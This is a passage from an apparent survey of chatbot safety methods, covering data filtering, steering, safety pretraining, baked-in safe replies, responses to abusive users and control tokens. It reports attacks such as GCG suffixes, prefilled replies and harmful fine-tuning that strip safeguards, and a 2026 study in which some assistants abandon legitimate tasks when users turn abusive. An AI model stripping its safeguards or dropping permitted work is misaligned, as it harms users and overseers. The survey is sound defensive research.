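The author filter discarded far more data but was less effective. Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes write something toxic, and this filter keeps all of their posts. Its threshold could also exclude someone with a better record than average, since a classifier flagged 16.5% of Reddit users' own replies in their tests. Someone just below the threshold could still contribute one flagged post in every eight or nine.

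After fine-tuning, the difference between the filters almost disappeared. Xu and colleagues don't explain this, but the likely reason is that both networks trained on the same polite conversations, and the author-filtered one had more bad behavior left to correct. Its rate fell by almost five points, while the other's hardly changed. If the test used 2,000 openings, as it did for the larger models, differences of less than about 1.5 points could be chance, including the remaining gap and the small rise from 5.8% to 6.8%.

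It is harder to tell how much filtering still helped at that point, because there is no fine-tuned, unfiltered network of the same size to compare. The fine-tuned BlenderBots with 90 million and 2.7 billion parameters had rates of 9.5% and 10.0%, which suggests that filtering removed roughly another third. Later training sometimes leaves less of filtering's effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the filter removed discussion of AI, rather than toxic text, from pretraining data, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining).

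Filtering did not noticeably worsen the networks' conversation. Perplexity on friendly ConvAI2 conversations was almost identical for all three networks, even the one trained with 70% of the data removed.

### A model that has never met abuse

Xu and colleagues nevertheless doubted that filtering could protect a chatbot from hostile users, because a model trained without examples of abuse does not learn how to respond to it. The comment filter may make this worse because it drops an example whenever the thread is offensive, even if the reply is a good one, such as a calm answer to an insult.

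This argument was not tested directly, because Xu and colleagues did not run the adversarial test on the filtered networks. The nearest evidence is DialoGPT, which also trained on filtered data. In that test, judges found 52.8% of its replies acceptable, or 61.7% when Xu and colleagues imposed BlenderBot's minimum reply length, compared with 55.0% for BlenderBot. Filtering gave DialoGPT no clear advantage, though the two chatbots differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also cite experiments with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, in which models trained on cleaned data still produced toxic text after certain prompts.

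If the argument is right, a model trained on filtered data should be worse at recognising abuse and harder to teach how to respond to it. Later experiments tested both predictions.

### What a toxicity filter costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) directly measured how well models recognize toxic text. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. Perspective API, a Google service, gave each page a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed pages above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, so any consistent difference between the models had to come from pretraining.

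The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages, was the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset.

Filtering also affected ordinary question answering. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the data and made almost no difference. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% and lowered the average score by 2.0%, and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39% and lowered the score by 2.7%. The inverse filter, which removed 8%, raised the score by 1.7%.

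Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have done worse simply because they had less text, but their own results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Removing 27% of C4 with a filter for writing quality raised the average score by 1.2%. The kind of text removed also matters. Pages with high toxicity scores were longer than average and scored higher for quality than pages with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, a second collection the researchers studied, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, as well as some of the best writing. A toxicity filter therefore removes good prose along with abuse, and some harmless writing in minority dialects.

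A more direct check is to remove the same amount of harmless text and compare the results. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with small models, using a training corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so in this case performance fell because there was less text, and most of the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text in particular.

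Filtering out whole pages therefore has a modest drawback, and it also makes models worse at recognising abuse, as one would expect from Xu and colleagues' argument. Neither experiment tested how the models would answer an abusive person.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make toxicity easier to suppress later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding 4chan posts to a model's pretraining data.

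Their explanation concerns how networks represent concepts. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a position in space, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space. If toxicity has such a direction, developers can push the activations the opposite way while the model writes.

But a network has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measured this overlap as the entanglement of a concept i:

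Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is the same as another or exactly opposite to it. When toxicity is heavily entangled with a harmless concept, suppressing one also disturbs the other.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement value is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). The researchers began with a toy network that had to represent 12 sequences in 4 dimensions, which gives a minimum of 0.43. They made some of the sequences rare in the training data and found that these were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as the rare sequences became more common. A filtered corpus makes toxic text rare, so it might leave toxicity entangled in the same way.

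They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, and 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total training data. To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a small unit that passes information between tokens. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none, but the 4chan model also had more heads that separated toxic from harmless text especially well.

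The intervention, known as inference-time intervention or steering, uses the 30 most useful of those heads. It shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model writes, without changing the model's parameters. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote after prompts from two test sets. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means steering has damaged its general ability.

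| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

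Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. When steered, it was less toxic than the clean model at every strength on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. A 10% share of 4chan data worked best. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the clean model.

The advantage of adding 4chan posts is smaller than the lowest scores suggest, because strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, making its perplexity about 1.8 times as high. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). On ToxiGen the 4chan model is far less toxic (8.19 against 19.82), but on RealToxicityPrompts it is slightly worse (14.28 against 13.33). Weak steering is better evidence for adding 4chan posts, since it cut toxicity on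 both tests with almost no increase in loss.

The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of post-training that uses pairs of replies to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.02. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning, with scores of 28.00 and 25.78.

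Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The attack worked on 46% of requests against the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% against the strongly steered 4chan model. With 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

### Rewriting and labelling instead of deleting

Developers who accept that models need some exposure to harmful material can rewrite it before training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe pages to explain their subjects with context and warnings. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, along with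 articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. After safety training, all the main models had rates near zero. Even harmless training can weaken safety training, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again.

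With unfiltered pretraining data, the attack success rate after the maths training was 38.8%. Keeping only pages with a score of 0 raised it to 43.8%. The rate fell to 33.6% after adding the rewritten pages, to 25.1% after then adding the refusals, and to 20.0% after then adding the moral lessons. Maini and colleagues attribute the initial rise to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe material, much as Xu and colleagues had predicted. The rise is smaller than the later falls, though, and the test used requests for harmful help rather than insults.

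A further step was to label unsafe text with a special marker during pretraining. When the finished model wrote a reply, the decoding procedure discarded partial replies that were likely to lead to the marker. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which suggests that the timing mattered.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another weakness of pretraining on safe text, using invented medical facts. Some training texts gave the outcome a drug causes, and others gave the drug that causes a given outcome. Only telling someone which drug would produce a dangerous outcome counted as harmful. A warning that a drug can cause heart failure was acceptable, since patients need to know about side effects.

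The researchers removed all the harmful texts and trained a small model on the rest. The model could still infer harmful answers from warnings in the remaining text. When an attacker supplied the opening of its reply, it gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after fine-tuning on harmless data it did so 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

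They instead taught the model to check itself. They split the pretraining text into short passages and inserted a "safety reflection" after each one, labeling it "Safe" or "Unsafe". The smallest Qwen3Guard model supplied the labels for ordinary web text. An end-of-text marker followed each "Unsafe" label, so the model also learned to stop there. In the artificial world, safety reflections reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

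The approach also worked on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web pages. Even after an attacker had fine-tuned it on harmful answers, it complied with only 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for both an ordinary model and the one that Maini and colleagues had released. Those models had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. In a better-controlled test, using reflections in both pretraining and post-training, rather than in post-training alone, raised the share of unsafe replies that the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, although slightly more of the replies it flagged were actually safe.

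The 7% also depends on the company keeping control of the model, because the company has to mix a few safety examples into the attacker's data and make every reply start with a verdict. Without those measures, the rate rose to 79.5%. Anyone who downloads an open model can skip them, so safety reflections do not solve the problem that made Xu and colleagues want protection inside the model.

### Where the results conflict

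Li, Chen and colleagues kept raw toxic text in the training data, whereas Maini and colleagues rewrote or labelled it. Despite this difference, both found that models pretrained only on clean text were harder to make reliably safe. Li, Chen and colleagues scored the toxicity of generated text, while Maini and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests. Neither study compared raw toxic text with a rewritten version of the same text.

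The results on rewriting are harder to reconcile. Rewriting lowered the attack success rate for Maini and colleagues, but in the artificial medical world it did worse than deletion, with attack rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The kind of harm probably explains part of the difference. An insult is harmful because of its wording, so a polite rewrite removes most of the harm. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a system that rewrites only the toxic parts of a corpus. Training on the result reduced toxicity probability, a measure of how often a model produces toxic text, from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A rewritten warning about a poison, by contrast, still names the poison. The kind of harm cannot be the full explanation, because Maini and colleagues also tested requests for dangerous information. The artificial world may also exaggerate how easily a small model recovers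 such information.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model needs to know a subject well before developers can teach it to handle that subject safely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from pretraining data by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. They could still align the filtered models in the medical domain afterwards, which goes against the idea that removing knowledge makes later training harder.

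Much medical knowledge consists of specialised facts and terms that a filter can find, but offensive conversation is harder to detect because it often uses ordinary words that are toxic only in context. Filtering therefore seems better suited to keeping knowledge out of a model than to teaching it how to behave, although a direct comparison would need both kinds of data in the same experiment.

### Filtering conversations during fine-tuning

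Many developers fine-tune an existing model on their own conversations instead of pretraining one. Those conversations may contain abuse that nobody has noticed or that an attacker has planted. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a filter is enough in this situation.

The researchers mixed toxic conversations into friendly ones and fine-tuned several models, including a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot and LLaMA-2-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. In one mixture, 30% of the examples had openly offensive replies. In the other, 10% had subtler problems, such as agreeing with a toxic remark, expressing a stereotype or overlooking signs that the user might harm themselves. The table shows how often the fine-tuned chatbots gave toxic replies to toxic messages. The filter's classifier was also a version of LLaMA-2-Chat, which labelled a conversation toxic if it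 classified continuing as unsafe.

| Fine-tuning data | BlenderBot, offensive | LLaMA-2, offensive | BlenderBot, subtler | LLaMA-2, subtler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples added | 4.6% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples, no filter | 14.2% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 6.5% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 6.5% |

Filtering reduced toxicity, but never to the level of a chatbot trained without the added examples. The filtering classifier was good, with an F1 of about 90, so the results show how much a chatbot can learn from the few toxic examples that remain. Commercial classifiers left more of them in, with OpenAI's moderation service catching 36.5% of the replies that overlooked a risk to the user and Perspective catching 19.7%. The true rates of toxic replies are probably higher than those in the table, because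 the classifier that graded the chatbots missed about 40% of toxic examples in its own test.

Replacing flagged replies with a prepared safe one worked much better than removing them. It was still not enough for LLaMA-2 on the subtler problems when the flags came from a commercial classifier, so Cheruvu and colleagues added a DPO step. For each flagged conversation x, they paired the safe reply s with the original toxic reply t and trained the chatbot to reduce

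−log σ(β[log(π(s|x)/π₀(s|x)) − log(π(t|x)/π₀(t|x))])

In this formula, π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before the DPO step. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training discourages large changes. The formula rewards the chatbot for making the safe reply more likely and the toxic reply less likely, so the chatbot learns from the toxic examples what to avoid.

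With this step, LLaMA-2 did better than its version without toxic examples in all but one combination of classifier and replacement method. On the subtler problems, its rate fell to 3.2%. With DPO after filtering but without fine-tuning on replacement replies, the rate was 30.9%. The full procedure roughly doubled fine-tuning time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours on two processors, not counting the time to write the replacement replies.

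Commercial developers combine these stages on a far larger scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model with 501 billion parameters. Before pretraining, the company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and removed sensitive personal information. It deferred filters for specific harms to future models.

Most of the specific safety training came afterwards. The company fine-tuned a separate safety model on examples that included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests that look dangerous. It then trained that model further with rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and transferred the resulting behaviour to Beam. Some of the fine-tuning conversations contained unsafe replies in earlier turns, and the model learned to recover and refuse what came next. This gives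 the model the practice with hostile conversations that Xu and colleagues had feared filtering would take away.

In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company did not report results for a version without the pretraining filter, so the filter's effect on these rates is unknown.

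## Training safe replies into the chatbot

Filtering leaves a chatbot with few examples of how to answer a hostile message. Xu and colleagues also tried a method they called baked-in safety, which keeps the hostile messages in the training data and replaces the answers with safe ones. It uses a safety classifier only to prepare the data, and the finished chatbot runs without one, so someone who downloads it has no separate safety layer to leave out.

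### Replacing the answers

The method has four steps:

1. The classifier examines the last message of each training conversation and the reply that the chatbot would normally learn to imitate.
2. If it flags either one, a prepared reply takes the original reply's place. Xu and colleagues tried non sequiturs and a canned apology, which says that the chatbot isn't sure what to say and thanks the user for talking.
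3. The chatbot trains on the altered and unaltered examples in the usual way.
4. A weight sets how often training draws an altered example. Without it, the prepared replies could dominate a dataset as toxic as Reddit.

In one example, someone writes that they hate everyone and asks whether that is acceptable. The other person says it is and adds that they hate the writer too. A chatbot trained on the original data learns to give that answer. The filtered dataset omits the exchange. The baked-in dataset keeps the message but replaces the answer with a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops. A harmless exchange about the names of someone's two cats is the same in all three datasets.

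Like the comment filter, the method discards any calm answers to insults, so the chatbot learns to leave an unpleasant subject but not to discuss it.

Xu and colleagues first trained a 400-million-parameter network this way from scratch, replacing the replies in half of the flagged examples and discarding the other half. After pretraining, a classifier flagged 0.05% of its replies to Reddit openings, compared with 15.9% for the unfiltered network. But it changed the subject even in friendly conversations, and its F1 on ConvAI2 was 0.072, compared with 0.153 for the unfiltered network.

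Fine-tuning on polite conversations restored the F1 score but removed most of the protection. The share of flagged replies rose to 13.2%, about twice the rate for networks trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned the same way. The safe replies therefore had to be in the fine-tuning data too, and mixing in enough non sequiturs cut the flagged share to 0.2% with almost no loss of F1.

### Safer on Reddit than under attack

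Xu and colleagues either fine-tuned the existing 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on altered data or trained a new one from scratch. They also tried preparing the data with a second classifier, trained partly on labels from another classifier.

| Chatbot | Reddit: flagged | Reddit: prepared replies | Ordinary chat: prepared replies | OK rate | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
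| Plain BlenderBot | 10.0% | – | – | 55.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned, canned apology | 1.8% | 50.4% | not reported | not tested | 40% |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur, second classifier | 1.6% | 53.2% | 0.5% | 78.3% | 49% |
| From scratch, non sequitur | 0.1% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 45% |

On Reddit openings, fine-tuning with non sequiturs cut the share of replies that the classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%, largely because the chatbot changed the subject. The weight set the balance between staying on topic and avoiding flagged replies. At the lowest weight, the chatbot almost never changed the subject, and the classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. At the highest weight, which produced the results in the table, the chatbot changed the subject after two-thirds of the openings.

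Many of those non sequiturs were probably unnecessary. The comment filter applied a similar check to Reddit data and removed only 30% of the examples. If the test openings resembled that data, more than half of the non sequiturs came in exchanges that the classifier would have accepted.

The improvement was smaller in the adversarial test. The OK rate rose from 55.0% to 75.6%, but it was 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a safety layer. That gap of 11.6 points exceeds its margin of error of about 8 points. With the second classifier, the gap was 5.6 points (78.3% against 83.9%), which could be due to chance.

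Xu and colleagues don't explain why the layer did better, but it must help that the layer checks the finished draft. Once a baked-in chatbot starts an ordinary reply, nothing stops it from finishing it.

The chatbot may also have learned to react more to the style of Reddit than to offensive content. The version trained from scratch changed the subject after 97.2% of Reddit openings but only 0.4% of ConvAI2 openings. The adversarial conversations are closer in style to small talk between a crowdworker and a bot, and many of the attacks are open questions with no offensive words, so a chatbot that relies on style would treat them as friendly conversation. Better training data might have helped, but Xu and colleagues did not try baking in their adversarially trained classifier.

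The engagingness results are also weak evidence that people like non sequiturs. Judges preferred plain BlenderBot to the version with the canned apology by 60% to 40%, a significant difference, while none of the versions with non sequiturs lost significantly. Xu and colleagues concluded that non sequiturs are more engaging because they start a new conversation. But the judges were reading ordinary chats, in which the main non-sequitur version never changed the subject, so their preferences mainly show that the training did no noticeable harm to normal conversation. It is also unclear why the canned apology made that version so much less engaging, since it made up only 1.2% of the version's replies to ConvAI2 openings. It may have been more common in the live chats.

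### What to say to an abusive user

When a user in the adversarial test said that women belong in the home, plain BlenderBot agreed. The version with baked-in safety training proposed talking about Piccadilly Circus. That reply is safer, but it may not be the best one. How chatbots respond to offensive messages matters because between 5% and 30% of what users say to them is abusive, according to estimates cited by Dinan and colleagues.

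For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) distilled 109 typical abusive messages, most of them sexual, from 600,000 customer conversations. They sent the messages to commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa, older rule-based programs, chatbots trained on data, and, for comparison, chatbots built for sexual conversation. Crowdworkers then rated the 2,441 replies by whether they would be acceptable behaviour at work.

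Raters scored polite refusal highest, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by no answer (0.45). Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34 each. Individual ratings varied more than these averages did, and the best reply depended on the situation. After sexual demands, raters slightly preferred a reply that avoided a direct answer. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes the lowest score of any reply, while younger raters ranked them near the middle or higher.

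Replies that onlookers approve of may not change how an abuser behaves. In 2020, Hyojin Chin and colleagues studied abusers' feelings by asking participants to abuse three chatbots, which either avoided the subject, responded with empathy or hit back. Participants reported less anger and more guilt after talking to the empathetic chatbot, and rated it the most capable. But people who insult a chatbot because a researcher asked them to may react differently from people who choose to do it, a weakness Cercas Curry and Rieser had pointed out in an earlier study of the same kind.

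Two studies from Stanford University avoided this problem by testing replies on real users of Amazon's Alexa. Both measured the re-offence rate, the share of conversations in which the user said something offensive again after the chatbot's reply. The first was *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020), and the second, larger one was *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021).

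| Chatbot's reply | Re-offence rate, 2020 study | Re-offence rate, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss it | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Declines, using the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Declines and proposes a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Declines, uses the name and proposes a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathises and proposes a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Objects and proposes a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
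| Asks why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asks why, using the user's name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

In both studies, the most effective reply declined to discuss the subject, used the person's name and changed the topic. In the first, using the name made the reply more effective, but changing the topic didn't. In the second, changing the topic roughly halved repeat offences, and using the name helped only when combined with a change of topic.

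The second study deserves more weight because it had between 836 and 1,859 conversations for each kind of reply. Its result is also easy to understand, since a chatbot that declines and then stops gives the user no new subject to respond to, and most users who offended again did so in their next message. The effect of using someone's name is less certain because the chatbot could do this only with people who had volunteered one.

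These results support using non sequiturs, which decline a subject and propose another, to stop abuse. But Li, Soylu and Manning warned against relying on such replies. Alexa has a female voice by default, and more than half of the offensive messages were sexual, so if the assistant never objects, users may conclude that harassing women has no consequences. Dinan and colleagues also cautioned against judging replies by re-offence rates alone.

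More recent evidence from *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?* (De Grazia et al., 2024) suggests that some people prefer more assertive replies. Women tended to choose replies that called the request harassment, while men leaned towards more neutral ones.

The studies recommend different replies partly because they measure different things. Onlookers prefer a polite refusal, changing the subject does most to end the abuse, and an assertive reply makes clear that the behaviour is wrong. A chatbot can also object before it changes the subject. In the larger Alexa study, this was about as effective as politely declining and then changing the subject.

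### Accepting criticism

Sometimes the chatbot says something offensive and the user objects. BlenderBot handled such objections badly. When a person responded to one of its unsafe remarks by saying there was no need to attack someone for thinking differently, BlenderBot denied attacking them and then called them a loser.

Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, trained chatbots to respond politely when someone objects to an unsafe message. They took 7,049 short excerpts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, each ending in an unsafe message. One group of crowdworkers wrote objections to these messages, and another wrote polite replies that accepted the criticism. 7,881 complete examples remained after checking. They fine-tuned BlenderBot on these examples and an equal share of ordinary conversation, so that it wouldn't apologise all the time.

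The share of replies to criticism that apologised rose from 19.2% to about 90%. When judges chose the reply more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they preferred the new chatbot to plain BlenderBot by 83% to 17%, and to BlenderBot with a safety layer by 81% to 19%. They also found it more engaging than the version with the layer, by 65% to 35%. The layer changes the subject, which is a poor answer to a complaint. Because the judges saw these non sequiturs, this is a more direct test of them than the one by Xu and colleagues.

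The new chatbot was about as engaging as plain BlenderBot in ordinary conversation, but five stock replies made up 85% of its answers to criticism. It also sometimes apologised for things it hadn't done. For example, when it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920 and the user called that sexist, it apologised and promised to reflect.

An earlier version learned a false cue, as the baked-in chatbot may have done. The ordinary conversations in its training data came with descriptions of the speakers' characters, but the criticism examples did not, so it seems to have learned to apologise when a description was missing. It said "sorry" in 25% of its replies to ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those uses were appropriate. Removing the descriptions from all the data largely solved the problem.

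The chatbot also could not keep its promise to reflect, because criticism did not change its parameters. It could apologise for a remark and make it again later. Ung and colleagues acknowledged this and regarded the work as a first step towards chatbots that learn from what users tell them.

### Abuse during a harmless task

People often use current assistants for practical tasks, so a frustrated user may insult one while making a reasonable request. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the assistant keeps helping in that situation.

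In July 2026 they ran 448 conversations with eight models. Each conversation had five user messages about a single coding, factual, planning or writing task, in English or Chinese. In the main test, with 48 conversations per model, the user began politely, grew frustrated, then turned to insults and finally to sustained personal abuse. Three other models labelled every reply, and the majority label was final.

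The researchers separated behaviours that a single refusal rate would combine. In a hard disengagement, the assistant says it will not continue and offers no way to resume. In a soft withdrawal, it steps back less definitively, for example by pausing. They also recorded whether the assistant offered further help, did any work on the task, or objected to the user's tone. The table gives the share of final replies with each behaviour.

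| Model | Soft withdrawal | Hard disengagement | Objects to the tone | Works on the task | Offers help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.9% | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 35.4% | 27.1% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 22.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 14.6% | 100.0% |
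| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.6% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.2% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of the conversations, usually with a brief statement that it was leaving, and never objected to the abuse. Both Claude models always offered more help, but only about one in six of their replies included any work on the task. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually objected to the insults and carried on with the task, so an assistant can set a limit and still help the user.

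Hard disengagement never occurred in the first three replies, but it appeared in 4 of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth and final replies. The rates in English and Chinese were similar.

The figures for hard disengagement are more reliable than those for soft withdrawal. When people checked a sample of the labels, the automatic judges had an F1 of 0.84 for hard disengagement and about 0.65 for soft withdrawal. The judges also labeled each reply without the earlier conversation, which can make it hard to tell whether the assistant was still working on the original task. The study recorded only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether an app would have closed the conversation.

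### Safety in the first few words

These assistants had far more varied training than BlenderBot, but that training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chatbots with the pretrained models they came from, measuring how much the two models' probabilities differed at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

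Safety training had mainly taught the models how to begin a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even without safety training, starting the pretrained model's replies with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write safe replies refuse from the start and have no reason to write a reply that begins to help and then stops. Training from human feedback has the same gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening from which it could learn to recover. If a reply does start differently, the rest may be nearly as harmful as if the model had no safety training.

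Further fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of a reply, which helps explain why a small amount can remove a model's protection. Baked-in safety probably had a similar weakness, because every non sequitur opened with the same words, so the first few tokens determined whether the reply changed the subject. Nobody has tested whether this weakness is why polite fine-tuning undid the protection in the 400-million-parameter network.

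One remedy is to train on replies that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this extended the effect of safety training further into the reply and made the model more resistant to several common attacks.

Later work suggests that the model's internal activations still distinguish harmful from harmless content well into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A simple classifier can use the activations at that marker to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and the difference becomes clearer the further the reply has gone. Activations at ordinary words are much less informative. A system can use the classifier to stop a harmful reply partway through.

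*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but uses this instead of trying to spread the training through the whole reply. The model writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then its answer. It differs from an untrained model throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision, after which the differences fade. The protection still comes early in the reply, but no longer depends on the first few words of a refusal.

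## Control tokens and guided decoding

A control token is a label added to a chatbot's input that specifies what kind of reply to write, so the same network can produce a calm reply or a hostile one. This lets the operator decide part of how the chatbot responds to an unpleasant message, which baked-in safety determines during training.

### Learning what "safe" and "calm" mean

Xu and colleagues trained a network to use control tokens in four steps:

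1. A safety classifier labels the reply in each training example as safe or unsafe.
2. A token for that label goes at the end of the conversation that the network receives as input.
3. The network trains in the usual way to predict the reply. Replies that follow the "safe" token differ from those that follow the "unsafe" token, so the network learns to use the token as a clue.
4. Once the chatbot is in use, the token is always "safe".

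This method keeps abusive replies in the data and labels them as abusive, whereas a filter removes them. Style tokens work the same way, using labels from a classifier that distinguishes 215 conversational styles.

Xu and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter networks with these tokens on Reddit comments. The table shows how often the word list and the safety classifier flagged the networks' replies to Reddit openings before any fine-tuning on polite conversation.

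| Control token | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 16.1% |
| Safe | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Calm | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Cheerful | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Formal | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Relaxed | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Angry | 55.8% | 65.7% |
| Hostile | 39.1% | 81.4% |
| Unsafe | 22.8% | 74.4% |

The "calm" token cut the share of replies the classifier flagged from 16.1% to 3.8% and did better than "safe", although nobody had designed it as a safety measure. "Relaxed" was much less useful, perhaps because Reddit users swear when they are relaxed. Hostile replies contained fewer words from the word list than angry ones, but the classifier flagged more of them.

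The "calm" token showed no benefit when people tried to provoke the chatbot. In this adversarial test, judges found 60.0% of replies acceptable with "calm" and 62.2% with no token. With 180 conversations, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so "calm" could still have a small benefit, but not one close to the fourfold reduction on Reddit. The "hostile" token had a clear effect, lowering the share of acceptable replies to 21.1%. Xu and colleagues did not test the "safe" token this way.

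This is probably because "calm" describes a tone, and many of the unsafe replies in the adversarial test are calm. A style token doesn't discourage a friendly reply that agrees with an insult, like BlenderBot's reply about old people. It can help when the chatbot can evade the user's question. When a user asked how the chatbot felt about "lesser competent folk", the calm version called it a good question and said it had no opinion, while the hostile version swore at the user.

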